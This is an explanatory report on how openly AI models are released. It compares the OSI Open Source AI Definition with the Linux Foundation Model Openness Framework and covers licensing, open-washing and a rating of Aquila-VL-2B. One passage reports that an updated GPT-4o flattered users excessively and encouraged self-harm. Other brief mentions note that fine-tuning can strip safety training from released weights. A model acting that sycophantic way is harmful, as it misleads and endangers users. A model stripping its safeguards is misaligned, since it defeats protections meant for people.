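# Degrees of AI model openness and open-washing in safety and transparency ratings

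## What can be released with an AI model, and what ratings measure

A developer can publish all, some or none of an AI model's components: the numbers it learned in training, the code that runs it, the code and data used to train it, and the papers that describe it and report its test results. The developer can also attach legal conditions to anything it publishes. People use "openness" to mean some combination of how much the developer has published and how freely others may use it. Several organisations now grade openness, and others grade the same developers on how much they disclose and how carefully they handle risk.

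Publishing a component lets outsiders check it but may also let them misuse it, so it is unclear whether releasing more should raise or lower a developer's safety score. Many developers also call a release "open source" when it lacks important components or carries restrictions. How much does that label distort the ratings that rely on it?

### How a model is made, and which components result

An AI model learns its behaviour from examples, unlike most software, which engineers write as explicit instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes this process in stages. Developers first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. In the next stage,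 pre-training, they choose an architecture, which is the layout of a network of simple processing units and the connections between them, and run the data through it. Whenever the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections. The numbers that represent these strengths are the model's weights, also called parameters.

Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model" and, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), a set of checkpoints, which are saved snapshots of the model. In post-training, the developers refine the base model with sample answers, human feedback and safety training, which produces the final weights and test results. They then put the model in a product with a chat window and, often, filters that block harmful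 requests and answers. The filters are separate from the weights, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

| Component | What it is | What it lets an outsider do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers | Run the model, given the architecture and inference code, and modify it by further training ("fine-tuning") |
| Architecture | The layout of the network | Inspect the design and put the weights to work |
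| Inference code | The program that passes a request through the weights | Run the model |
| Training code | The programs that prepare the data and adjust the weights | Inspect the method and, with data and enough computing power, repeat it |
| Training data | The examples the model learned from | Inspect what went in and, with the training code, attempt to reproduce the model |
| Evaluation data | Test questions and results | Check the developer's claims about performance and safety |
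| Documentation | Technical reports and "model cards", which summarise a model's uses and limits | Inspect the developer's account of the model |

Most of these components are of little use alone. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), someone who has only the weights, only the training code or only the dataset cannot reconstruct the model or verify that the published procedure produced the published weights. The inability to verify is the bigger problem for raters, because they have to take the developer's account of its training on trust.

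The weights carry most of the practical value. A person who has them can run the model at home for the price of hardware and electricity, choose a hosting company, or fine-tune the model on private data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, acknowledges these benefits in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), but objects that weights alone give only some insight into why a model produced a particular answer. It contrasts this with Olmo, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI released with the full training data and checkpoints. Researchers injected new information into Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise and forget it. They could not have gone back to the earlier stages of training with only the finished weights.

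### The range of release options

Bengio and colleagues distinguish several levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models that anybody can rebuild. The examples below are theirs, except the fully open one, which comes from the previous edition of the same survey, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). An API, or application programming interface, lets other people's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers.

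| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| API access to the model | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access to fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the developer's terms | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download the weights and run them anywhere | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
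| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Download and run everything, within the licence's limits | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | Download, use and modify everything freely | GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) |

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer withholds everything else or the licence forbids some uses. A fully open release also includes the training data, the full training code and the documentation.

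The list ranks releases on two things at once, the components and the legal terms. BLOOM is above DeepSeek R1 because the BigScience project published its data and code. Yet BLOOM's licence restricts what people may do with it, while DeepSeek put R1's weights under a permissive licence. A company building a product could reasonably call R1 the more open of the two, and a researcher studying training data would say the opposite. Some releases don't fit anywhere on the list. Meta at first published the code for its original LLaMA model without the weights, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) recounts, and then someone leaked the weights. Anyone who wants a single openness score has to judge how much a missing dataset counts against a restrictive licence, because no technical fact determines this.

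### What a licence does

A licence sets out who may legally use, change and redistribute a file, and on what conditions. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require little more than keeping the licence text and copyright notice. They cannot rule out particular uses, because the Open Source Initiative does not approve any licence that discriminates between fields of activity, a point that *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) applies to AI safety. A developer that wants to forbid weapons work, for example, must therefore write its own terms. Meta wrote its own for Llama, with restrictions on use and on competitors, so anyone can obtain a Llama file but may not have the right to use it as they want.

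The same paper counts permissive licence terms on 61.4% of the top 500 models it examined. But *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes licensing as the most contested component, with leading releases still relying on custom "community" or "open-weight" licences.

A model can also carry a permissive licence label without including the documents that the licence requires. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, 2026) audited 6,664 models, along with the datasets behind them and the applications built on them. Of the models, 95.8% lacked the licence text that their label requires, and only 3.2% had both the text and the copyright notice. Much of this is probably carelessness, but it is still a problem for a company whose lawyers need the missing document.

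It is unclear whether licences bind model weights at all, because copyright protects human authorship and an algorithm sets the weights. No court has settled the question. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) states that open source licences were written for software, and it treats weights as data, which data licences suit better. A rater who awards points for an "open licence" is therefore partly giving credit for a document that may not be legally enforceable.

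### Openness, transparency and safety

An openness score measures which components a developer has released and on what terms. A transparency score measures how much the developer discloses about its data, computing power, model, policies and impact, whether or not it releases anything to download. A safety score measures how well the developer assesses and reduces the risk of harm from its models.

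A model's weights can be open while its training data is not, as with DeepSeek's R1. The weights are free to download, modify and sell services on, so R1 would score well on any scale that rewards usable weights. But DeepSeek withheld the training data and, according to *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek* (2025), important details of how it processed that data. R1 would therefore lose points on a transparency score that covers data sources. A company can also keep its weights private but describe its data and methods at length.

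Measures of openness and transparency partly overlap. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) reproduces some of the indicators in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on disclosure. A closed developer can satisfy one indicator by clearly describing in writing every stage of building the model. On another, developers earn a point for releasing code that lets third parties train and run the model, which is a form of openness. However, this code need not match what the developer used internally, so it may not show how the model was actually trained.

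Neither kind of score shows much about safety work, so two developers could earn the same openness score after very different amounts of testing. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned them the way an attacker might, and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high-risk capability. Other developers are not required to do the same. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight AI across several jurisdictions, found large differences in safety practice between developers and no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release weights.

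### Open-washing

Michelle Thorne, an internet policy scholar, coined "openwashing" in 2009 by analogy with "greenwashing". In AI it means presenting a release as open or open source when the developer has withheld key components or the licence restricts use. A release can have one of these problems without the other, and writers differ in which they emphasize. Linåker and colleagues apply the word to models that developers market as open source but release under restrictive licences. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, emphasize missing components that outsiders would need for scrutiny or reuse.

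The label is worth having for several reasons:

- **Reputation.** People associate open source with sharing and outside scrutiny. Jasser (2026), in *‘Open-Washing’ Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It*, describes open-washing as borrowing that credibility, and points out that governments now want it too: China promoted open source AI as a path to inclusive development at a Shanghai conference in July 2026.
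- **Adoption.** In the developer survey behind Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79% used open models and 71% closed ones, with half using both. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has explained the Llama releases in these terms, saying that wider use helps to make Llama better.
- **Legal relief.** The European Union's AI Act lifts some duties from models that count as open source.

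Mozilla counts any model with downloadable weights as open, but in its own analysis of sixteen notable open releases, none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires. The Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry a licence the Initiative approves. It interprets this as developers signalling openness, but adds that such a licence does not make the models open source AI. Smith and colleagues observe that fuller releases, such as Olmo, typically get less attention and use than the big corporate models.

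*Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examined r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, and found users who cared more about what a model could do for them than about formal definitions. They knew they could never afford to retrain a large model, so the missing training pipeline mattered little to them. This is a fair objection to treating every partial release as a fraud, but a much weaker defence of the "open source" label, because the people who rely on the label include regulators and raters, who need to look inside. On a scorecard with one yes-or-no column for "open source", both Llama and Olmo might get a yes, and a reader would wrongly conclude that outsiders can examine Llama's training data.

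### Weights cannot be recalled

A developer can correct a misleading label, but it cannot take back weights it has released. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, the company updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Hosting sites can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual wrongdoers, but a determined person will find another copy.

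The developer also cannot see who is using the model or cut off someone who abuses it. Users can easily switch off external filters, and fine-tuning can remove the safety training in the weights. Thousands of open-weight text models already circulate in versions fine-tuned for this purpose. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, and that "tamper-resistant" protections, which are meant to survive modification, can therefore at best make removing safeguards laborious.

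A developer has to put any protections in place before release. One promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that this resists harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may weaken useful abilities. But results vary, and Casper and colleagues mention an attempt to filter data for gpt-oss that did not work.

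None of this means that an open release does more harm than good. The weights of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent researchers to do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Many analysts would judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. By that measure, releasing a weak model's weights adds little risk. But Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small increases can add up to a large one. The best open models are also no longer weak. Mozilla estimates that they are about four months behind the best closed models.

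The effect on safety also depends on which components a developer releases. Casper and colleagues want more openness about methods and evaluations, which would help others build and test safeguards without giving anyone a working model, but training code is a harder case. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* points out that publishing the best training settings can make a released model more capable, and possibly more dangerous. It also says that publishing the code for cleaning and labelling data makes it easier for others to recreate weights that a developer kept private.

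## The Open Source AI Definition: a pass-or-fail test

The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024. A release either meets the definition or fails it. The Initiative's earlier definition for software requires developers to supply source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". For ordinary software, that means the text programmers write rather than the machine-readable file compiled from it. The phrase is much harder to apply to an AI model, because nobody writes the weights or could usefully edit billions of them by hand.

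According to the Open Source Initiative's account, work on the definition began in 2022 and staff proposed to finish in 2025. Partner organisations objected that this was too slow, fearing that by then "open source AI" would lose any clear meaning and European regulators would write their own definition. The board therefore set a deadline of October 2024. It also required examples of existing AI systems that met the definition, which later affected where the drafters set the threshold for passing.

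### What a developer must publish

The Open Source Initiative starts from four freedoms, which it adapted from the free software movement. Anyone who receives the AI system must be free to:

- use it for any purpose, without asking permission
- study how it works and inspect its components
- modify it for any purpose, including to change its output
- share it with others, modified or not, for any purpose

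People can exercise these freedoms only if they have the "preferred form" for making modifications. For a machine-learning system this has three elements:

| Element | What the developer must publish | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| Data information | A description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system | Terms the Initiative approves |
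| Code | The complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data | A licence the Initiative approves |
| Parameters | The weights and other configuration settings | Terms the Initiative approves |

The data information must include a complete description of all the training data, even data that the developer cannot share. The description must explain where the data came from, what it covers, and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled, processed and filtered it. The developer must also list all the training data that is publicly available or that others can get from third parties, including for a fee, and say where to find it.

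The code must show exactly how the developer prepared the data and ran the training, including the settings. It includes supporting tools such as the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model processes. The requirement for parameters is looser. The final weights appear to be enough, because the Initiative mentions intermediate checkpoints only as something a developer might include.

The table uses "terms" in two rows and "licence" in one because it is unclear whether copyright covers weights. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* leaves the legal mechanism open but calls for an explicit assertion that the parameters are freely available to all. A developer may also require anyone who shares a modified version to use the same terms, as "copyleft" software licences do.

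The requirements are the same whether a company describes its release as a system, a model or a set of weights, so a company can't avoid the test by claiming only that its weights are open source. Under the Initiative's definition, "open source weights" must come with the data information and code used to produce them, which most open-weight models lack.

### Why a description of the data is enough

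The drafters did not require developers to publish all their training data. They divided it into four classes by what the law allows, with a different duty for each:

| Class of data | What others can do with it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Copy, modify and reshare it | Share it |
| Public | Inspect it for as long as it stays available | Say where to find it |
| Obtainable | Get it, possibly for a fee | Say where to get it |
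| Unshareable | Nothing directly | Describe it in detail |

Medical AI is the Initiative's main example of the last class. Patients may let a developer train on their records without agreeing to have them published. Another hospital could use a detailed description of those records to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. The drafters also considered Indigenous knowledge, which communities often protect through rules that do not fit open licensing.

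Copyright can prevent developers from sharing training data even when the material is easy to find online. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) explains that European law lets developers train on some copyrighted works but not redistribute them. The rules also vary by country. Italy, for instance, claims a state copyright over Michelangelo's *David*. Every large dataset contains some copyrighted material by accident, so under a strict data requirement, a model could lose its open source status whenever someone found an example.

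The Initiative argues that requiring open data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. Open Future, a think tank that works on open data and content, accepts that this is a practical problem. In Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024), Alek Tarkowski and Paul Keller write that openly licensed material lacks the volume and diversity needed to train large models.

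These are good reasons for withholding some data, but not data that a developer could lawfully share. The Initiative's documents don't quite match on this point. Its FAQ includes "all legally shareable data" in the preferred form and says that open data must be shared, while the definition itself only requires a list of publicly available data and where to obtain it. A developer who followed the definition alone could publish just links, which can stop working.

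The drafters also left the data out because of a vote. In early 2024, four groups of volunteers each examined a different system (BLOOM, OpenCV, Llama 2 and Pythia) and voted on which components people need in order to use, study, modify and share it. They rated the training code, inference code, architecture and parameters as required, the code for preparing data as likely required, and the training datasets as only "maybe required".

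The organisers drew their line just above the "maybe" group, a choice they described as arbitrary. They then checked how a definition that didn't require training data would sort known models. They wanted it to include Pythia, a model from the non-profit EleutherAI whose dataset faced a legal challenge in the United States, and to exclude Llama, Grok and Phi. It did both. Sorting familiar cases is a reasonable way to calibrate a threshold, but the resulting list of passes and failures then isn't independent evidence that the threshold is in the right place.

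### One model that passes and one that fails

Volunteers reviewed 13 systems against the draft definition, mostly in May 2024. Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, passed, while Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model, failed.

*Data information.* The Allen Institute published Olmo's training data, which is more than the definition requires. The Open Source Initiative treats the data requirement as met in its checklist for reviewers when the datasets are available. Meta withheld the training data for its Llama models and, as Open Future notes, gave no information about it. Llama 2 therefore fails this requirement, and a reviewer could end the assessment here because the test has no partial credit.

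*Code.* To pass, Olmo needed its data-processing, training and inference code under approved licences. Publishing inference code alone would not satisfy this requirement.

Anyone can obtain the parameters (weights) of both models, but Meta's licence restricts what people may do with Llama 2, which conflicts with the freedom to use a system for any purpose.

Llama 2 therefore has two problems, its licence and its missing data information, and the second is more fundamental. The Initiative grouped BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon separately as models that would pass if their developers changed the licence. It listed Llama 2 with Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral as lacking required components, so a permissive licence would not have made it pass. DeepSeek's R1 should fail for the same reason, despite its permissive licence.

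The 2024 verdicts are weaker evidence than they appear in a published list. Most volunteers could not finish their reviews because they couldn't find the necessary documents. They also worked from drafts of the definition. An LLM360 employee reviewed the project's own models, Amber and CrystalCoder, and both passed.

The Initiative does not regard any of these results as certifications. It reviews legal documents and has said that it will not review individual AI systems, just as it does not review software projects. So there is no official list of models that pass, and no official verdict on models released since. Raters who want to record whether a model meets the definition have to judge that themselves, and may have the same trouble finding documents as the volunteers did.

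### Can anyone study a model without its data?

The exclusion of training data was the most disputed part of the drafting. The Initiative recorded objections from participants who wanted all training data to be openly available because people need it to understand and improve a model. Others wanted a guarantee that outsiders could reproduce the model from the original data, scripts and logs. One suggestion was that developers who could not release the original data should supply synthetic data instead.

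The Initiative replies that training data is not the equivalent of source code. Anyone can reliably rebuild the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, from its source code, but AI training is hard to repeat even for the people who first did it. The software definition doesn't require exact reproducibility either, although it makes it possible. Someone who distrusts the unshareable part of a dataset can leave it out and retrain on the rest, or substitute their own data.

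This is convincing for the freedom to modify, since most people who adapt a model start from its weights, but less so for the freedom to study. Some questions depend on particular documents in the training data, such as whether it contained the questions in a benchmark test or malicious text that someone had planted. The Initiative lists copyright clearance and checks for this "data poisoning" among the benefits of its transparency rules. An outsider who has only a description of a hidden dataset, however detailed, must take the developer's word on these questions.

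It is also hard to tell whether a description is good enough. The definition requires enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but the only sure way to check is to build one, which would be very expensive for a large model. According to the checklist, when a developer withholds datasets, reviewers have to extrapolate from papers and other documents.

Open Future suggests reserving "open source" for models whose training data is also open, and giving releases that meet the current definition a different name. It says the current requirement matches what many observers call open weights. That understates what the definition requires, because an ordinary open-weight release includes neither the complete training code nor an account of the data. Open Future itself describes the data information rule as a clear minimum that exposes corporate open-washing.

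As the definition approached its first anniversary, FOSS Force, a news site about free software, interviewed two prominent critics who object on other grounds. Amanda Brock, who runs the industry body OpenUK and once sat on the Initiative's board, thinks the existing software definition was sufficient. She would define openness separately for software, data and models, because each raises different legal issues. She also thinks the new definition encouraged others to write their own, and cites a Meta-sponsored report that did so.

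Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition and co-founded the Open Source Initiative, argues that if an AI remembers conversations, its users become contributors whose private remarks would have to be made public. This objection is weak because the definition covers the data used to train a system, and a product can store conversations without training on them. Someone running downloaded weights can also keep their conversations on their own computer.

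Perens has a stronger point about results. The definition was supposed to reduce open-washing, yet the Initiative's own anniversary report still described open-washing as a problem, and most AI vendors had not accepted the Initiative's authority. This shows that a clear standard is not enough when companies can ignore it with few consequences. The definition may still have had some effect, but nobody knows how developers would have behaved without it.

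### One threshold or a scale

The drafters also had to defend using a single threshold. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) summarised their paper *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* for the Initiative's forum during the drafting. They had surveyed more than 45 supposedly open language models and documented how companies were already open-washing them. They warned that a licence and its definition form "a single pressure point" for corporate lobbying. If a company can weaken one requirement, or meet it on a technicality, it gets the full benefit of the label. They prefer a graded assessment that combines many components, so a company gains less by gaming any one of them.

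In the same thread, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a contributor defending the Initiative's position replied that degrees of openness are exactly what open-washers want. The contributor argued that companies have spent decades promoting restricted software as nearly open source, and cited Microsoft's Shared Source Initiative as an early example. A developer that scores six out of ten can advertise that score. The contributor suggested adding a pass-or-fail column to graded assessments.

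The drafting process offers limited evidence on the lobbying worry. Two of the eight members of the volunteer group on Llama 2 worked for Meta and helped review the model, which still failed. Meta then publicly disagreed with the definition. This suggests that a large company may find it easier to bypass a threshold than to change it. A graded scale would also be open to lobbying, because someone has to decide how many points each component is worth.

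Whether to use a scale or a pass-or-fail test depends on the purpose of the assessment. Researchers comparing models learn more from a scale, but regulators granting exemptions and anyone deciding whether to call a model "open source" need a cut-off. An assessment can also combine the two. The Initiative describes its requirements as a threshold across the classes of the Model Openness Framework, a grading system from the Linux Foundation. Mozilla co-founder Mitchell Baker (2026) similarly recommends in *Europe and Open Source AI* that the European Union fund only projects that meet the definition, then offer more funding and computing power to those that exceed it.

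### A stricter standard, and the state of revision

A project can exceed the definition by qualifying as a digital public good. The UN-backed Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA) recognises open technologies that help meet the UN's development goals. Its standard requires developers to make all the data in an AI system available, so a medical model trained on private records would fail even if it met the Initiative's definition.

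*The Role of Open Data in AI systems as Digital Public Goods* explains that the Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA) recognises datasets only if they have fully open licences, and worried that an easier rule for AI would undermine the open data movement. The alliance accepted that fewer AI systems might qualify under the stricter rule.

The Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA) has recognised very few AI systems as digital public goods, if any. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* is inconsistent about the number. In a foreword, Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, states that the alliance has formally recognised none, while the main text mentions very few tentative approvals. The Open Source Initiative predicted this kind of outcome when it argued against requiring open data. The DPGA (2026) says it deliberately set an aspirational bar, but it is now reviewing how the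 open data clause applies to AI.

The Initiative is also reconsidering its definition but has not yet changed it. All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), the programme entry for a conference talk, listed an update on recommendations to the board for a new version. In autumn 2026 the Initiative scheduled small discussions in Raleigh and Barcelona about the definition's future, announced in its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026). Its website still showed version 1.0 when it published *ATO 2026* (2026) on 1 December.

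### Safety and use restrictions

The definition has no safety requirement. The Initiative says that nothing in it prevents developers from working responsibly, but regards the responsible development and use of AI as "a separate conversation". The digital public goods standard, by contrast, requires a system to do no harm by design. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* expresses doubt that a licence alone could satisfy that requirement, and calls for continued testing and a way of responding to incidents after release.

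Several components that matter a great deal to a safety rater are optional in the Initiative's checklist, including the model card and the evaluation data, code and results. A developer must publish the code it used for testing during training, but can pass without releasing any safety test results. A pass therefore shows that outsiders have much of what they need to examine a model, but it reveals very little about whether the developer examined it for dangers first.

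The freedom to use a system "for any purpose" also rules out licences that forbid harmful uses. BLOOM fails the test because it has such a licence, one of a family known as responsible AI licences. The Initiative objects to restrictions because it says they undermine the case for treating open source favourably in law. Its 2025 report mentions models that claim to be open source while limiting commercial use or the number of users. Because the definition excludes all restrictions, the Initiative doesn't have to decide which restrictions are well-meant.

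The drawback is that the definition treats a ban on harmful uses the same as a ban on use by competitors. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue that a responsible AI licence should count towards openness, or at least not against it. It is uncertain how much protection is lost by rejecting bans on harmful uses, because a licence may deter a company with lawyers but can't stop a criminal who has downloaded the weights.

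The code requirement could affect safety more directly. If a developer filters dangerous biological material out of the training data, it has to describe the filtering and publish the filtering code to meet the definition. Outside researchers could then look for gaps in the filter and reuse it for their own models. Someone who wanted to restore the missing knowledge would also learn what kind of material to add, though they would still have to find it and train the model on it.

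## The Model Openness Framework: three classes of release

The Model Openness Framework sorts AI releases into three classes, depending on which components the developer has published and under what licences. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts Linux and many other open source projects, runs the framework through its LF AI & Data branch. Researchers at the foundation and elsewhere first set out the scheme in *The Model Openness Framework*. LF AI & Data published version 1.0 of the formal rules in December 2024 as *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification*.

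The Open Source AI Definition accepts a description of the training data. The framework demands the data itself, but only for its highest class.

### The 17 components

Class III is the lowest class and Class I the highest. Each one requires everything in the class below it, plus the components in its own row:

| Class | Components it adds | What an outsider can then do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture; final weights; technical report or research paper; evaluation results; model card; data card; sample outputs (optional) | Use, modify and fine-tune the model, and build products on it |
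| II, Open Tooling | Training, validation and testing code; inference code; evaluation code; evaluation data; supporting libraries and tools | Understand the training process and check benchmark claims |
| I, Open Science | Research paper; datasets; data preprocessing code; intermediate checkpoints; metadata (optional) | Audit the whole process and build a similar model |

A data card summarises a dataset, including what it contains and how the developer collected it. Developers can combine documents, for instance by putting evaluation results in the technical report. They can also leave out standard benchmark tests that are widely available, as long as they name each test and its version.

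Class III requires more than an ordinary open-weight release provides. A release with weights, a short description and no data card does not qualify for any class. The specification also requires the final "optimizer state", a record kept by the training algorithm that lets someone resume training where the developer stopped. Most open-weight releases omit this record, but the specification requires it only "when applicable", which gives developers some discretion.

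### Completeness and openness

The framework tests a release for completeness and openness. Completeness is whether a component has been released, and openness is whether its licence lets anyone use, study, modify and redistribute it for any purpose. The designers separated the two because people were using "open" to describe a component's licence, its availability and even its thoroughness, so it was unclear what calling a model open meant.

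A component's licence either passes or fails. The specification also recommends a type of licence for each kind of component:

| Type | Components | Recommended licence |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Architecture, all programs, supporting libraries | Any that the Open Source Initiative approves, such as Apache 2.0 |
| Data | Weights, evaluation data, metadata | CDLA-Permissive-2.0, a Linux Foundation licence for data |
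| Documents | Reports, papers, cards, evaluation results | CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that requires only attribution |
| Datasets | Training, validation and test data | CDLA-Permissive-2.0 or CC BY 4.0, but any licence or none is acceptable |

Weights count as data, but the framework still accepts them under a software licence such as Apache 2.0 because many developers already license weights this way.

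The exception for datasets is much larger. A model can reach Class I, "Open Science", with training data that nobody has permission to reuse. *The Model Openness Framework* accepts unlicensed data in its licence table but says in its list of limitations that data must have an open licence. The lenient version is more realistic, since few developers could put an open licence on text they collected from the web, but it means that outsiders may be able to inspect a Class I model's data without the right to train on it or share it. It is also unclear how the framework treats a medical model trained on private data, because the specification requires developers to provide their datasets but then recommends that they document any limits on sharing for privacy reasons.

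### Why classes and not a number

According to *The Model Openness Framework*, classes are "more meaningful than a calculated index" because developers can see which components to publish to reach each level. Classes also prevent a developer from making up for a missing component with several less important ones, which is possible on a scale that adds up points. For example, a Class II model must include its training code, however good its documentation is.

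However, a class leaves out a lot of information. The Model Openness Framework compares BLOOM with GPT-J, an earlier EleutherAI model that counts as open under its Apache 2.0 licence. The paper calls BLOOM "source-available" because its licence restricts use, so BLOOM can't enter any class despite its published data and code. A weights-only release under the same licence would also get no class, even though BLOOM would be far more useful to someone studying training data.

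The Open Source Initiative's definition doesn't correspond exactly to any of the framework's classes. Class III requires a model card and evaluation results, which the Initiative treats as optional, so a release could meet the definition without reaching Class III. The definition requires the code that processed the training data, which the framework requires only in Class I, so a release could reach Class II without meeting the definition.

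OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) concludes that the definition did not gain support, and that approaches that separate the components, including this framework, are probably better. This isn't a neutral verdict, because OpenUK's head, Amanda Brock, was already a critic of the definition. But the framework does avoid one of the definition's problems, since reviewers can check whether a dataset was released more easily than they can judge whether a description of one is good enough.

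### Classifying Aquila-VL-2B

As of June 2024, no model rated with the Linux Foundation's tool for applying the framework had reached the top class, Fay (2024) reported in *Linux Foundation tool reveals the truth about "open" AI models*. Aquila-VL-2B, a small model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) that answers questions about images, was the first to reach it. LF AI & Data announced the rating and highlighted the model's open weights, training code and data.

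The last column of this table shows the highest class Aquila could reach if BAAI had withheld the component and published everything else:

| Component | What BAAI provides | Highest class without it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and final weights | Both, for download | None |
| Paper or technical report | A research paper | None |
| Evaluation results | Scores on image-and-text benchmarks | None |
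| Model card and data card | A model card that also describes the training data | None |
| Training and inference code | Both, according to the rating | III |
| Evaluation code and data | Results from VLMEvalKit, a public testing toolkit | III |
| Datasets | Infinity-MM, about 40 million pairs of images and text | II |
| Data preprocessing code | Included, according to the rating | II |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Snapshots from several stages of training | II |

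BAAI released the intermediate checkpoints on 19 November 2024. Until then, Aquila could have been Class II at best, despite its published dataset.

The framework counts only components with open licences, so a component without an open licence has the same effect as a missing one. The effect on a model's class depends on which component it is. If BAAI had forbidden military use of the preprocessing code, Aquila would have dropped one class. The same ban on the final weights would have left it with no class. The checkpoints have an Apache 2.0 licence, which is acceptable under the framework, although a data licence is preferable.

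Aquila's rating is more doubtful than it appears in the table, because BAAI did not train the whole model from scratch. According to BAAI's *Aquila-VL-2B-llava-qwen*, BAAI started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba, and SigLIP, an image model from Google. BAAI published the data it used to train the combined model, but Alibaba and Google have not published the data used to train their models.

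The specification's definition of datasets includes data for "any form of model training including pre-training". Read strictly, this would make Aquila a Class II model. LF AI & Data evidently applied the rule only to BAAI's own training. This is a defensible way to credit BAAI for its work, but researchers cannot tell from the published data whether a particular document was used anywhere in Aquila's training, even though the model's class is meant for end-to-end auditing.

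### The Model Openness Tool

Anyone can classify a model with the Model Openness Tool, a website where they fill in a form listing the model's components and licences. LF AI & Data's *Model Openness Tool* describes how the site decides which licence applies to each component:

1. If the component has its own licence, the tool uses that.
2. Otherwise, it uses the licence given for that type of component (code, data or documents).
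3. If there isn't one, it uses the licence for the whole release.
4. If there is no licence at all, the component is not open.

An open licence of the wrong type passes with a warning. The site then shows the model's class and lists which components have valid licences, which have invalid licences and which the developer hasn't released. This list provides much of the information that the class leaves out. For example, it would show BLOOM's published data.

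People add models to the public list by submitting entries through GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The submitter doesn't have to be the developer, so a critic can enter a model that its developer would rather not classify. Developers whose models qualify can display a badge on their pages.

Nobody is responsible for auditing the entries, and no central authority assigns classes. *The Model Openness Framework* relies on developers to report on their own models and on the community to dispute false claims. Its designers think that a developer who misrepresents a model will only harm its own reputation. This may work for famous models, which many people examine, but errors in the entry for an obscure model could go unnoticed for a long time.

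Arnaud Le Hors, an IBM engineer who co-chairs the group behind the framework, presented the tool at Open Source Summit North America in May 2026. Brockmeier (2026) covered the talk in *MOT* for LWN, a Linux and free software news site. Le Hors said that many models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, don't meet the basic requirements of an open source licence. Some licences cap the number of users and others forbid military use. He compared this to the early days of open source software, when projects wrote their own licences and caused "a lot of chaos".

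Le Hors also described people who download a model, fine-tune it and republish it under a different licence, which they have no legal right to do. The tool is poorly suited to catching this because it evaluates the licence named on the form. A fine-tuned version of Llama labelled Apache 2.0 would look open unless someone checked where it came from. The framework's configuration file, which lists a release's contents, has a field for the original model that a reviewer could use to compare the two licences.

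### One licence for everything: OpenMDW

A developer that follows the framework's licence recommendations needs at least three licences, for code, data and documents. The Linux Foundation worked with Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and others on a single replacement, as it explains in *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025). OpenMDW, short for "Open Model, Data and Weights", covers every component in a release except those with their own licence.

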